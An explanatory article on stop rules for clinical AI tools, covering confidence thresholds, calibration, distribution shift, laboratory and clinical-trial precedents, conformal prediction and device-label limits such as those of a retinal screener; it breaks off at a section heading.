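# Stop rules for clinical AI: when a recommendation must be rejected whatever the model's confidence

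## What a stop rule is

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns a patient's data into something a clinician might act on, such as a risk score, a suspicious area marked on a scan, a treatment recommendation or a written answer from a language model. Many tools attach a probability or score to each output, called the model's confidence. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for practising clinicians, points out that the people who must act on these outputs did not build the models, and that few of them have seen the validation data. The confidence figure may be their only guide to whether they should trust an output.

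A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a hospital must reject an AI tool's recommendation, whatever the model's confidence. For example, the condition may be met when the patient is a child and the developers designed the tool for adults, or when the last blood pressure reading is nine hours old.

This example uses a hypothetical hospital tool and invented figures. The tool uses the records of adult patients on general wards to score each patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail) and recommend antibiotics. Its intended use covers those patients, that setting, the inputs from the record and the task of recommending treatment. The tool makes 10,000 recommendations a month, and 200 of them would be hazardous if a clinician followed them. A hazard is a situation that can lead to patient harm, such as giving penicillin to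 someone with a severe allergy to it, or leaving very low blood pressure untreated.

### What it is easily confused with

A confidence threshold resembles a stop rule, but it depends on the model's score and a stop rule does not. With a threshold, a hospital might display only recommendations that come with a sepsis score of 80% or more, a practice known as selective prediction. Suppose the tool scores a patient at 97% and recommends a penicillin, but the patient's record contains a past anaphylactic reaction to penicillin. The threshold lets the recommendation through. The score may even be correct, since the patient may well have sepsis, but it does not measure the risk from the allergy, so no threshold can reliably prevent the error. A stop rule on recorded allergy would reject the recommendation whatever the score.

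Under a stop rule, the clinician has no button for accepting the rejected recommendation. One way to enforce this is a hard stop, an alert in the electronic record that blocks an action or requires a third party's approval. A warning with a button to continue would still let the clinician accept the recommendation, and it would rely on a tired person reading one more message. Abdelqader and colleagues describe tools that fire so often that they become background noise. They cite a sepsis model from the software company Epic, used at hundreds of US hospitals, which at one large centre generated alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

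Clinicians can also disagree with a tool, and Abdelqader and colleagues want them to, treating its output like a junior colleague's recommendation. But clinicians can override a tool only if they notice the problem. The same article cites mammography experiments in which incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced. A stop rule takes effect even if nobody at the bedside spots the error. It covers only the failures that somebody foresaw, so clinicians still need the freedom to disagree when other failures occur.

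Some language models decline to answer some questions. In *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer*, the psychiatrist Lesaca (2026) defends this as a safety mechanism. One clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, reportedly declined 19% of real clinical questions in a comparison with general-purpose models. But such a refusal still comes from the model, which may fail to refuse when it should. Lesaca's examples of missing facts that should halt an answer include kidney function, gestational age and the QT interval (a measure of heart rhythm that some drugs lengthen dangerously). A hospital could check for each of these outside the model, and that check would be a stop rule.

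### One patient or the whole tool

A case-level stop rejects the output for one patient at one moment. The hospital can carry it out in several ways, alone or together. It can withhold the output, so that the antibiotic recommendation never appears on the screen. It can block the order, so that a clinician who has seen the recommendation can't order the penicillin through the prescribing system. Or it can hand the case to a person, such as a pharmacist who receives the patient's name and the reason for the stop. The patient may still have sepsis, so each stop needs a fallback, which is the care pathway that staff follow when the output is rejected.

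A system-level pause switches the tool off for a ward, a hospital or a patient group until someone has reviewed it. The trigger is usually evidence about many patients, or a change in circumstances that makes all the outputs doubtful, as when a US hospital paused a sepsis model in 2020. A single grave event can also be enough.

Back, Choi and Youn (2026), in *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, planned for both levels in a South Korean trial of an AI voice coach for elite athletes with competition anxiety. The software estimates tension from the athlete's speech and uses the estimate to pick the next exercise. If a session yields fewer than three usable utterances, the software ignores the estimate, runs the exercises in a fixed order and logs a flag. An utterance is usable if it has at least 1.5 seconds of speech, a signal at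 least 10 decibels above the noise, and no clipping. This is a case-level stop with a built-in fallback, and it depends on the quality of the recording, regardless of the model's estimate.

For the trial as a whole, the investigators listed events that immediately suspend new enrolment and all further sessions. These include a suicide attempt and a single confirmed case in which an athlete expressed distress of the most serious grade and the software raised no alert. The investigators must notify the ethics board within 24 hours, and enrolment resumes only with its approval. Scheduled assessments of athletes already enrolled continue during the suspension.

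### Calibration, shift and the two ways to be wrong

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the sepsis tool is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients it scores at 80% have sepsis. A tool can rank sicker patients above healthier ones every time and still be poorly calibrated, because its percentages are far too high.

Developers fit a model to one body of data and hospitals use it on another, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. The patients may change. If the hospital opens a cancer unit, for example, many patients will have white cell counts lowered by chemotherapy. The frequency of disease may change. If sepsis becomes half as common, a score of 80% will probably overstate the risk. The relation between findings and outcome may also change. Suppose doctors used to order a lactate test only when they suspected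 sepsis, and the model learned to treat the order itself as a sign of danger. Once the hospital tests everyone on admission, the order is much weaker evidence of sepsis. Abdelqader and colleagues list new laboratory equipment and new coding practices among the causes of declining model performance, and they write that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

The remaining terms describe how well the stop rules perform. Suppose the hospital's rules reject 600 of the month's 10,000 recommendations, and a later review of every case sorts them as follows.

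| Recommendations in one month (invented) | Stopped | Issued | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 150 | 50 (missed stops) | 200 |
| Safe to use | 450 (false stops) | 9,350 | 9,800 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Coverage, the share of cases in which the tool's output is still issued after all the rules have run, is 94%. There are 50 missed stops, which are hazardous outputs that no rule stopped, and 450 false stops, which are safe outputs that a rule stopped. That is three false stops for every hazard caught. The rules reduce the hazardous share of the outputs clinicians see from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 190. Rejecting every output would eliminate missed stops but make the tool useless. In practice, the hospital will know less than the table shows, because a missed stop looks like any other recommendation until somebody checks it.

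### The laboratory precedent

Clinical laboratories already hold back results by rule. In auto-verification, software releases a test result to the ward without human review if the result passes a set of checks. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes such a system at a 535-bed university hospital in Türkiye whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. All the checks run concurrently. If a result fails any of them, the software sends it to a specialist and names the rule it broke.

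One check looks for potassium above 7 mmol/L together with low calcium, low magnesium or low levels of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase. This combination suggests contamination with EDTA, an additive in some blood tubes that binds calcium and is commonly supplied as a potassium salt. The analyser may have measured the sample accurately, but its precision would not reveal whether some of the potassium came from the wrong tube. A stop rule for AI likewise rejects recommendations because of problems that the model's confidence would not reveal.

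Laboratories also have a counterpart to the system-level pause. Staff regularly run control materials, which are samples with known properties, through the analyser. In Çinpolat's laboratory, a failed control halts automatic release. US federal regulations, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, go further and bar a laboratory from reporting any patient results until control results meet its criteria. They also require a written procedure for what to do if a test system becomes inoperable, which amounts to a legal duty to have a fallback.

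Errors in stop rules can also be counted the way laboratories count errors in autoverification. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted results that the software held but a technologist would have passed (false stops), and results that the software passed but a technologist would have held (missed stops). They found neither in the samples they checked from a five-day trial at their Beijing hospital. During three months of routine use, they reviewed 381 held cases and found that 36 had tripped only the limits on normal range, which were too strict for several hormones. After the team loosened those limits, the share of specimens released automatically rose from 75.2% to 77.8%. The check for missed stops found none in 151 released cases, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, the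 same as the share of hazardous recommendations in the invented sepsis tool.

A stop rule for a sepsis model differs from a hold on a laboratory result in two ways. A specialist who reviews a held potassium result can order a fresh sample, or release the original result if it looks sound. A sepsis recommendation is a prediction about a patient who may be deteriorating, and a fresh sample can't check it the same way, so a stop rule requires the clinician to decide without the recommendation. There is also no control material for sepsis. A hospital can replay old cases to check that the software still works, but old cases will not show that the patients have changed.

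Laboratory rules also hold back many results. In Çinpolat's hospital, 71% of individual results passed automatically but only 21% of tubes did, presumably because one held result is enough to hold up a tube. Results were most often held because they fell outside the release limits, and results from emergency patients passed less often than routine ones (65% against 73.3%). These holds are tolerable when a specialist is waiting to review the results, but a sepsis tool with rules of the same design could withhold its recommendations most often for the sickest patients on the ward.

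### The precedent from clinical trials

In many clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts reviews the accumulating results and can recommend stopping early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the practice in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The committee works from a written charter, ideally in place before the first patient enrols, so that nobody changes the stopping criteria after seeing the results. The FDA also notes that it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Both ideas suit AI tools. If a hospital needed as much evidence to pause the sepsis tool as to adopt it, it would pause far too late.

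Some trials set an exact boundary for stopping. In the protocol for *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of ways to shock patients in cardiac arrest, the investigators planned one analysis for harm after 450 patients had enrolled. The boundary was a one-sided p value below 0.0005, meaning that if the treatments were equally safe, a difference at least as unfavourable as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times. But Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, complain that stopping guidelines are often vague or missing.

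Even an exact stopping boundary is rarely binding. The monitoring committee makes a recommendation and the sponsor decides, though in DOSE VF the principal investigator made the final decision. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, a British trial of clot-preventing drugs for people having vein procedures, left safety stops to the committee's judgement, with no statistical criterion. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for drug regulators, recommends in its draft E20 guideline that rules for abandoning an apparently ineffective treatment should be non-binding, because the decision is "usually not an algorithmic process".

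That reasoning holds for a committee with weeks to weigh results from hundreds of patients, but not for a single recommendation at two in the morning, so a case-level stop has to bind without discussion. A system-level pause can combine an automatic rule with deliberation. Back and colleagues made the suspension of their trial automatic and left the decision to resume with the ethics board.

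## Why high confidence does not make a prediction safe

A rule that rejects a recommendation made with 97% confidence needs a better justification than general caution, because a reasonable model is wrong less often when its confidence is high. Some proposals for clinical AI therefore rely on a confidence threshold alone, with a person handling whatever falls below it. Under the right conditions, such a threshold mathematically guarantees a limit on how often the model is wrong. But those conditions often fail in hospitals, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much harm an error does.

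### What a threshold can guarantee

Selective prediction withholds some outputs, reducing coverage, to lower the error rate among the rest. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, measured this trade-off in intensive care. They trained a logistic regression model on MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from one Boston hospital. The model converted a weighted sum of measurements from a patient's first 24 hours into a probability that the stay would exceed 72 hours. Confidence was the probability of the more likely answer, so a 20% chance of a long stay counted as 80% confidence in a short one.

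The model was wrong about 222 of 1,000 test patients. Its confidence helped to find these errors, since withholding the 235 least confident predictions removed 82 of them, whereas withholding 235 at random would have removed about 52.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether other information could improve on it. Their rule combined confidence (C) with a score for the quality of the model's explanation (E) and a score for agreement with clinical guidelines (S). It issued a prediction when

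0.60C + 0.44E + 0.16S ≥ 0.70.

The two extra scores hardly varied from patient to patient, so the rule made the same decision as confidence alone in 99.4% of cases. When the team fitted the weights to the outcomes, confidence received all the weight. The explanation score was also unrelated to how useful three physicians found the explanations. Those explanations contained errors, such as describing normal temperatures as fever, so a better score might still help.

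A threshold that worked on past patients may fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues therefore tested a certified threshold as well, which works as follows:

1. The hospital chooses an error budget, such as 20% of issued predictions.
2. It collects calibration cases, which are past patients whose outcomes it knows.
3. For each candidate threshold, it counts the errors among the predictions that pass, and calculates how probable so few errors would be if the true error rate were above the budget.
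4. It adopts the lowest threshold for which that probability is very small, after a correction for having tried many thresholds.

The error rate among predictions issued for new patients from the same population then stays within the budget with at least 95% probability. This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it does require the calibration cases and the new patients to be exchangeable. That means that if the two sets of records were shuffled together, no one could tell from the data which set a record came from.

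With 500 calibration cases and a 20% error budget, the procedure that provides this guarantee issued only 15% of the prolonged-stay model's predictions on average. In half of the 1,000 random splits of the data, it found no acceptable threshold and issued nothing. At a 10% budget, it found an acceptable threshold in only one split. Under the 20% budget, a threshold that issues predictions for 380 of the 500 patients is accepted only if about 53 or fewer of those predictions (14%) are wrong, and this model's error rate at that coverage was about 18%. More calibration cases would allow the hospital to certify more predictions, but they would not make the model more accurate.

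Models that predicted death in hospital did far better, issuing 86–97% of their predictions while staying within a 10% error budget. But only 9.2% of patients died in the sample from eICU, a database covering about 200 US hospitals. Predicting survival for every patient there would also meet that budget, without withholding any predictions, and every error would be a missed death. A missed death and a false alarm count equally toward an error budget, so a hospital also has to check which kinds of error the model makes.

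In the prolonged-stay test, about 140 of the model's 222 wrong predictions had high enough confidence to pass, whichever rule the team used. One patient was a 77-year-old with normal kidney function, normal vital signs and eight recorded diagnoses. The model put the chance of a long stay at 22%, but the patient stayed more than three days. Some errors like this are unavoidable, since even perfectly calibrated 78% predictions are wrong 22% of the time. Stop rules are meant for other failures, where the confidence is misleading or has no bearing on whether the action is safe.

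### The argument for calibrated prescribing

The choice of threshold matters most when no clinician sees the decision first. H.R. 238, a bill in the US Congress, would allow AI systems to qualify as prescribers, and Utah is piloting an AI agent that processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a system needs calibrated confidence for each prediction and must pass the case to a clinician when confidence is low. Regulators mostly ask for average performance at the time of clearance, which does not help an autonomous agent decide which patient to refer. LaRocco and colleagues point out that the agent can base that decision only on its confidence estimate.

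A survey of 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority, most of them from one university-associated hospital system, found that two-thirds (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing without a calibrated mechanism for escalating cases. On a five-point scale comparing each design with an agent that never escalates, they rated the calibrated version 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06. They therefore considered a threshold on unreliable confidence worse than no threshold. The survey measured what clinicians would accept, so it can't show that a calibrated threshold would prevent harm.

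Calibration is a sensible minimum requirement, but a tool can be calibrated across a whole group of patients and still be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose the sepsis tool gives 100 patients an 80% chance of sepsis, and 80 of them have it. Ninety are general medical patients, of whom 78 have sepsis, and ten are transplant patients, of whom two do. The tool is perfectly calibrated on the whole group, yet only 20% of the transplant patients have sepsis. The hospital would discover this only if it checked them separately, and ten patients are barely enough for that check.

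LaRocco and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They distinguish cases that are ambiguous for everyone from cases the model handles badly because its training data included too few like them, and they want the system to withhold its recommendation in the second kind of case. An ordinary probability does not separate the two. A score near 50% may reflect real clinical ambiguity, while a case entirely unlike the training data can score close to 100%.

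### A more accurate model can clear fewer patients safely

Developers usually summarise a model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A higher AUC does not guarantee that a model is safer at every threshold. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, found a counterexample when they compared two FDA-cleared tools on 1,000 screening mammograms, 400 of which showed cancer.

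The safety-aware ROC method starts from the reliability clinicians demand. Low-scoring images can skip the radiologist only if at least the required share of them are free of cancer (the negative predictive value). High-scoring images can be escalated automatically only if at least the required share of them show cancer (the positive predictive value). A radiologist reads all the images in between.

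One tool had an AUC of 0.928 and the other 0.882. At reliability targets below 95%, the tool with the higher AUC left radiologists less work. But at a target of 100%, which allows no cancer among the cleared images, it could clear only 167 images, while the other tool cleared 290.

The reversal is possible because AUC is an average over every pair of one cancer and one benign image, 240,000 pairs in this case. Suppose a tool gives one cancer the lowest score of all 1,000 images. That cancer appears in 600 pairs, so the mistake lowers the AUC by at most 0.0025, but the tool can no longer clear any images at the 100% target. At strict targets, safety depends on the tool's worst confident errors, which have little effect on AUC.

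Kim and colleagues caution that thresholds this strict rest on very few images and may be unstable. The 100% figure also applies only to the images in the study, because the method sets the cut-off using the scores of those same cancers. Even if future cancers come from the same population as these 400, about one in 400 will score lower than all of them. Cancer was also present in 40% of the study's images, compared with usually less than 1% in ordinary screening, and positive and negative predictive values change with the frequency of disease. The team simulated frequencies down to 1%, but had to reuse the same 600 benign images.

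### An input far outside the training data

Confidence can also be wrong because of what enters the model. Consider a deliberately simple sepsis model with one input, blood lactate, which often rises when tissues are short of oxygen:

logit p = −4 + 0.8 × lactate in mmol/L

Here p is the probability of sepsis, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). For a lactate of 2 mmol/L, the logit is −2.4, which gives a probability of 8%. Some laboratories report lactate in mg/dL, where the same result is 18. If the software passes on the 18 without converting it, the logit becomes 10.4 and the probability 99.997%.

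Each additional unit of lactate multiplies the formula's predicted odds of sepsis by about 2.2, however high the lactate goes. If the developers' patients had lactates between 0 and 10, the data support the formula only over that range, where its confidence never exceeds 98.2% in either direction. A cautious hospital that issued only predictions with at least 99% confidence would therefore reject every prediction within that range. It would accept only those for patients with a recorded lactate above about 10.7, where the developers had no data to support the formula.

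A limit on plausible values might not catch the mistake either, because a few critically ill patients do have a lactate of 18 mmol/L. A check that the unit is mmol/L would catch it.

Neural networks can fail the same way. Many are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. A classifier made from these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for every class is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, much like the lactate formula.

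Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 100% on inputs far from its training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two or more classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top score and the others then grows without limit.

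The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region, a condition the paper describes as very weak. Then for almost every input x, and for any ε > 0, there is an α > 0 and a class k such that

exp(fₖ(αx)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε.

In this formula, fₖ is the score for class k, and the left-hand side is the softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities. As α grows, the network's confidence in one class approaches 100%, whether or not that class is correct. The lactate model is the simplest case, with one region and two classes.

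Hein and colleagues note that two common remedies fail for inputs far from the training data. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant to make a model less overconfident, only increases the distance at which the model becomes overconfident. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the model has high confidence on these inputs.

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly apply to models that read images, where pixel values have a fixed range. Even so, researchers have often seen networks classify unfamiliar images with high confidence. Radial basis function networks behave differently. They score an input by its closeness to the training examples, and they give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from every example. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to have low confidence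 on noise images, and this lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs too.

A hospital that buys a finished tool usually can't retrain it, but the hospital can check units and ranges before the data reach the model and add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data.

### The same score when the disease is rarer

A positive result can become much less likely to be right even when every input is correct and familiar. Suppose the sepsis tool flags 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity). The hospital then extends the tool from a high-risk ward, where 10% of patients have sepsis, to a ward where 2% do.

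| Per 1,000 patients (invented) | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 47% | 14% |

On the high-risk ward, nearly half of the flagged patients have sepsis, compared with one in seven on the other ward, even though the tool is equally good at telling patients with sepsis from those without it on both wards. A clinician who follows every flag on the other ward would treat about six patients without sepsis for each one who has it.

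Individual scores become inflated in the same way. Suppose a score of 80% was accurate for a patient on the high-risk ward. The odds of sepsis were 1 to 9 before the tool ran and 4 to 1 afterwards, so the patient's findings multiplied the odds by 36. On the new ward, the odds start at 2 to 98. If sepsis looks the same on both wards, the same findings multiply those odds by 36, and the true probability is 42%, but the screen would still show 80%.

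When a disease becomes rarer, the model overestimates risk, so its low scores become more trustworthy. Among the unflagged patients in the table, the share without sepsis rises from 97.6% to 99.5%. A hospital could reasonably stop treatment recommendations on the new ward while still using the tool to identify patients at low risk. If it knew the new frequency, it could also recalculate the scores. But no individual record would reveal the problem, because each patient looks like patients the model has processed before, and only the proportion with the disease has changed.

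### Treatment hidden in the outcomes

A model can be accurate and well calibrated on a hospital's own patients and still give dangerous advice if past treatment shaped the outcomes it learned from. In the standard example, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the plan was to treat the low-risk patients outside hospital. One of the models produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia.

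The pattern in the data was real. In slides from a talk, the computer scientist Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma often went to a doctor sooner, and that doctors considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that lowered the asthma patients' risk.

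The model estimated the risk of death under the usual care, but the decision to send a patient home depends on the risk without that care. The records contained little evidence about that risk because doctors rarely sent these patients home. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die under the usual intensive treatment and 20% would die if sent home. A score of 5% would be calibrated on past records, and more records of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because they received the same treatment.

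The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule. Neural networks had been the most accurate models in the project, but the team judged them too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. Caruana reasoned that a neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and that even if someone removed that pattern, nobody would know what others remained. In later slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) reports that a history of chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway also appeared to lower the risk in the pneumonia data.

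A stop rule could reject any recommendation to send home a pneumonia patient with asthma, but it would not cover a similar pattern that nobody had discovered.

### A correct prediction and a harmful action

Caruana's slides also note that the original pneumonia model suits health insurers, who want to know what will happen under ordinary care, but that it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Whether a prediction is good enough depends on the action that follows, and even an entirely correct prediction can be followed by the wrong action.

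The penicillin allergy in the sepsis example is a case of this, and a short calculation shows why no level of confidence can solve it. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. The expected gain from treatment is

pB − (1 − p)H.

When B and H are both positive, the gain is positive if p exceeds H/(B + H), so that value is a sensible confidence threshold. For instance, if treating a blood clot in the lung with an anticoagulant gains 10 units of health (B = 10) and treating a patient without a clot loses 1 unit (H = 1), the doctor should treat whenever the probability of a clot exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

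Now suppose the patient had a brain haemorrhage yesterday. An anticoagulant could restart the bleeding, so the drug does a net harm of 5 units if there is a clot and 15 if there isn't. The expected net harm is 6 units when the probability of a clot is 90%, and still 5 when it is 100%. B is now negative, so no value of p makes the drug worthwhile. The patient may urgently need another treatment for the clot, and the correct prediction can help clinicians choose it.

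An absolute contraindication is the clearest reason to reject a recommendation whatever the model's confidence. The threshold formula assumes that treatment helps patients who have the disease, and an absolute contraindication makes that assumption false. Relative contraindications reduce the benefit of treatment without making it negative, so a higher threshold or a clinician's judgement may be better than an absolute stop.

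### When new patients stop resembling the old ones

Conformal prediction, another widely studied way of attaching a guarantee to a model, also depends on exchangeability, as the certified threshold did. It gives each case a set of possible answers, built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%.

To build such sets for a diagnostic model, a developer might take 99 calibration cases with known diagnoses and give each a misfit score, which is high when the model gave the true diagnosis a low probability. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose misfit score is at or below the cutoff. If the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the misfit score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first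 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. A hospital could issue the output when the set contains a single diagnosis and refer the patient to a clinician when it contains several.

The argument holds for any model, however poor, as long as a new patient's misfit score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. If the model fits new patients worse than the calibration cases, the new patients' scores will cluster near the top, and fewer than 90% of the sets will contain the right answer.

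This can happen even when the patients are the same. In October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, a newer version of the International Classification of Diseases with about five times as many diagnosis codes. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) trained a model to predict heart failure and stroke, using insurance claims up to 2013 from people with coronary artery disease. Its AUC declined gradually over the following months, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. The researchers had translated the old codes into new ones using an official mapping, but some codes still became about twice as frequent after the switch. Calibration cases from September 2015 would not have been exchangeable with patients from November.

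*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) reports a more severe test from outside medicine, using data from the COVID-19 pandemic. It applied conformal prediction to eight supply-chain tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping conditions. The models were trained on data from before February 2020, calibrated on data from February to July, and tested on data from after July. The prediction sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. After July, the rate at which they did so fell by 0.1 percentage points for one task and by 77 for another.

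On the tasks where the models failed worst, they became more certain as they became less accurate. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, so they could not show which models would fail. A model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor, though not a reliable one. One model took 43% of its total feature importance from one input, yet its performance barely dropped. The pattern was also much weaker for other types of model. Although these tasks came from supply chains, the same ranking argument applies in hospitals, where models can also rely heavily on one input, such as whether a doctor ordered a lactate test.

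Newer methods are designed to preserve a guarantee when conditions change. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) certifies a separate threshold for each known regime, meaning a set of conditions with labelled examples. In a hospital, regimes might be individual wards, or the periods before and after a coding change. The system applies the threshold of the regime closest to each new input, or a stricter threshold if the input resembles none of them. A separate model estimates the risk of error from several signals, including how evenly the probability is spread over the options.

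The guarantee depends on calibration cases and new cases being exchangeable within each regime. It also requires labelled cases from every regime, which may take a hospital months to collect. For shifts the system has not encountered before, Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible and report only how often the method failed in practice.

One study tested small language models on text tasks such as sorting news articles and banking requests, with a target error rate of 10%. A certified threshold on a learned risk score exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, while one on the model's highest probability exceeded it in 5 to 15. Conformal sets exceeded it in 9 to 14, although they are designed to contain the right answer, not to limit errors among issued predictions. Certification allows a 10% chance of failure even when its assumptions hold, or about three failures in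 27 tests, so the best result is close to what the guarantee would permit. This is encouraging evidence about the data shifts tested, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to a new patient group, and none of the tests involved patients.

### Language models with evidence missing

Clinical language models often work from incomplete records. A model can then answer with what it has, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how three models choose among these options. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the available evidence on 50 synthetic patients, making 200 situations, without telling the models how much was missing.

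In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose different actions on identical evidence. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases when it had three-quarters of the evidence. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence, and still did so in 50% of cases when it had all the available evidence. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra handed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since the researchers switched off GPT's reasoning and left the other two models at their defaults.

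Yang and Wu then tested whether asking for more information helped. In 105 situations where Qwen had asked, they revealed either the item it chose or one picked at random. Qwen then gave a diagnosis 68% of the time with its chosen item and 57% with a random one. Of these diagnoses, 65% were correct with the chosen item and 67% with the random one. The sample was too small to settle either comparison, but the information appeared to affect how often Qwen gave a diagnosis more than how often its diagnoses were correct.

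Letting Qwen ask questions hardly changed its overall rate of wrong diagnoses. It avoided 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses made by a version that could only decide or abstain, but made new errors elsewhere. It also lost 43 of that version's 105 correct diagnoses.

The data set records the right diagnosis for each patient, but not whether the model should have decided, asked or deferred, so the study can't show which model behaved best. A hospital can decide in advance that certain facts are required. If a drug's dose depends on kidney function, the software can check for a recent creatinine result before requesting a dose from any model. The outcome then doesn't depend on whether the model tends to answer, as Gemini does, or ask for more information, as Qwen does.

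## Stop conditions already set by device labels and law

A hospital that wants stop rules for an AI tool can start with existing conditions. Each limit in the developer's description of the tool's intended use can become a rule, and statutes, regulators and contracts add more. The hospital then has to find out which of these conditions the software enforces, because many appear only in a manual.

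In the US, a device's label limits what the manufacturer may promote, but doctors are generally free to use an authorised device on patients the label doesn't cover, which is known as off-label use. A doctor who does this usually has a reason, but an AI tool that runs automatically on every record can be applied off-label to thousands of patients without anyone having decided that it should be. Turning the label's limits into stop rules prevents this, even where the law would allow the use.

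### A retinal screener that can reject a photograph

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* describes it as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Practices with no eye specialist can therefore use it, but their staff may be unable to spot a wrong result.

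FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, the agency's 2018 record for what was then a new type of device, limits IDx-DR to detecting retinopathy that is more than mild. In Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a consultancy's summary of the FDA file for a later version, the intended use covers adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and a single camera, the Topcon NW400. These limits give a clinic four things to check: the patient's age, a diabetes diagnosis, no earlier retinopathy diagnosis and the camera model.

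When the FDA announced the authorisation in April 2018, it named further groups for whom clinics should not use the device:

- pregnant patients, because retinopathy can worsen very quickly during pregnancy
- patients who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye
- patients with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters
- patients with a previous diagnosis of macular oedema, severe non-proliferative or proliferative retinopathy, radiation retinopathy or retinal vein occlusion

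The word "adults" can be misread, because US device law treats anyone under 22 as a paediatric patient. The main trial of IDx-DR enrolled people aged 22 and over, so a clinic that set the minimum age at 18 would be screening patients the trial did not include.

The software itself enforces one condition, adequate image quality. It needs two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula (the area responsible for sharp central vision) and one on the optic disc, each with a 45° field of view. Innolitics gives the minimum resolution as 22 pixels per degree, or about 1,000 pixels across the image. If the photographs are good enough, the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months. If they aren't, it returns "insufficient quality" and no disease result. In the main trial, the software produced a disease result for about 96% of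 the participants whose photographs human graders could assess, though the rate is often lower in everyday clinics.

"Insufficient quality" is a case-level stop that the manufacturer built into the product. It cannot detect the other exclusions, because the software receives only photographs. A sharp picture of a pregnant patient's retina passes the quality check and produces an ordinary result, so clinic staff have to ask about pregnancy or look it up before taking the picture.

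### A watch app with a heart-rate range

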